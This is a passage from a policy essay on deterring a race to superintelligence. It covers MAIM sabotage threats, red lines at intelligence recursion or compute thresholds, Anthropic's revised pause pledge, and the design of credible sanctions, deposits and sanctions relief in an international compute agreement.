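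The essay also describes how fear of a sudden breakthrough could lead to war. If each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack earlier. Spying can reduce the uncertainty, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal some of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say they come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states that fear each other will consider sabotage anyway, and that it is better for them to discuss limits beforehand. (Their reply appeared in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits.) This is a persuasive case for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one for preferring it to a verified agreement, because an agreement would give states better information before anyone had to decide on an attack.

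Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that large numbers of AI systems carry out without human help. MIRI thinks this is far too late, because a state could turn the results into a decisive weapon soon afterwards. Intelligence recursion is also hard to detect from outside. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to make the threat.

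Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact lines, and that there would be time to respond because most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. But everybody would notice a blackout, whereas gradual automation inside a private laboratory involves no comparable event, so vague lines probably weaken deterrence more for AI.

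MIRI instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Inspectors can check whether such a line has been crossed, and they can also check a compute threshold by counting operations. But an early line also forbids useful and harmless work, and a government may be less willing to bomb a data centre over a violation that is still several steps from causing harm.

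### Whether anyone would order the attack

Sabotage, the most severe sanction, may also be the least credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several open questions, including whether repeated sabotage would work and whether leaders would order it. It also notes that security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet poor enough for a rival government to watch the project and disrupt it.

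If developers improve their defences, covert sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states not to harden their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. But developers also have good reasons to keep out thieves and spies, and outsiders can't easily tell a developer's motives from the strength of its defences.

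Two proposals from RAND researchers try to reduce the gain from a breakout instead of threatening to respond to one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival could not gain an overwhelming advantage just by reaching human-level AI first. Both proposals aim to lower G, the gain from a breakout in the basic condition. If resilience halves G in the example above, the required success rate for sabotage falls from 91% to 83%. Another advantage of resilience is that nobody has to decide in a crisis whether to use it.

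### A pledge revised under competition

Companies' promises to restrain themselves raise the same credibility problem. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 a rewritten policy took effect without that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

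Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

The argument may well be correct, and it follows the logic of Gan's table, where a party that waits while its rival advances gets the worst score. But outsiders most wanted the pledge to hold under the same competition that made it hard to keep, and the company was free to rewrite it. A government that promises to sanction violators can likewise change its mind when the trade losses become clear.

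A stricter pledge from one company would not have solved this, since its competitors could still have continued. A promise is easier to keep if it applies only while rivals accept the same limits. An agreement among governments could hold rivals to those limits, and it could also prevent any single party from changing the text on its own.

### Fixing the penalty and taking a deposit

Governments can make a threat harder to abandon by writing the penalty into law in advance. Miller attributes the deterrent effect of American nuclear sanctions partly to such laws. They work best at the start of a case. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law required sanctions, and the United States imposed them within days or weeks. In July Congress exempted credit for food exports, because farmers wanted to keep selling wheat to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive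 much of the rest. Two months of automatic sanctions might be enough for a training run that lasts a month, but they would not be enough for a hidden programme that lasts years.

A deposit avoids some of this weakness because the violator has already handed it over. Each party gives money or chips to a neutral holder, gets them back if it complies, and loses them if it is found in violation. If a follower caught in time in Gan's game also forfeited a deposit worth 1.0, it would lose 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the chance of a timely finding needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 22%. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement could then last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. The holder could also keep the deposit when a finding came too late for a restart to help, which would deter a little more.

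A deposit that large is hard to imagine between great powers, since 1.0 is a quarter of the value of strategic control over the other country. The holder might also hesitate to confiscate the deposit. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 and were still arguing more than three years later about whether they could confiscate them. The agreement would have to make forfeiture automatic after a finding of a violation, and so would need a high standard of proof.

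Deposits look more practical for companies. The shell company in the earlier example spent $14 million on computing and had no assets left to pay a fine. If the cloud provider had required a deposit of another $14 million before the run, the authorities could have taken that money.

### Small steps and several enforcers

Sanctions that increase in stages are more credible at the beginning, because the early steps do the sanctioner little harm. They also give an honest party time to correct a mistake. But a violator can use that time to finish its run. Four steps a week apart take up nearly all of a 29-day run, and the violator may accept three mild penalties to complete it. The sanctioner should therefore shut off the chips first, then add fines and trade restrictions in stages.

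Having several enforcers reduces the risk that the response ends because one government changes its mind. If three suppliers of essential equipment can each stop a violator, and each has an independent 50% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5%. But having several enforcers also raises the risk of a wrongful sanction. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of acting against an innocent party, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%.

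This advantage disappears if the sanction works only when everyone joins in. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* tries to explain why repeated statistical tests link more cooperation among sanctioning states to either no greater success or less. One likely reason is that coalition members resume trading with the target, which Drezner finds the backing of an international organisation helps to prevent. Governments also build large coalitions for difficult cases, which may contribute to the result. For compute, the participation of a few suppliers that a violator can't replace probably matters more than votes of condemnation from many countries.

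### Relief for a violator that stops

A violator has little reason to turn its chips off if the sanctions will continue anyway. Miller (2019) therefore recommends making relief prompt and meaningful once the parties reach a deal. Governments could offer export credits and tell companies which kinds of business are legal again. They could also settle the nuclear question without first demanding changes in every other dispute. Under a compute agreement, that would mean lifting chip restrictions when inspectors confirm that the run has stopped, even if the governments still disagree about tariffs or Taiwan.

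A promise to lift sanctions must also be credible. A review of Miller's book published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that President Trump's reversal of the Iran deal showed how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party. A government that has seen this may keep its forbidden chips as insurance. The agreement could make relief more credible with another reversed vote, in which restrictions lapse 30 days after inspectors confirm compliance unless a large majority votes to keep them.

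If all sanctions were lifted once a violator stopped, a party would risk little by trying a violation and apologising if inspectors noticed. The parties could instead restore the violator's access to new chips while keeping its deposit and requiring extra inspections for several years. The violator would then gain by stopping but still end up worse off than if it had complied from the start.
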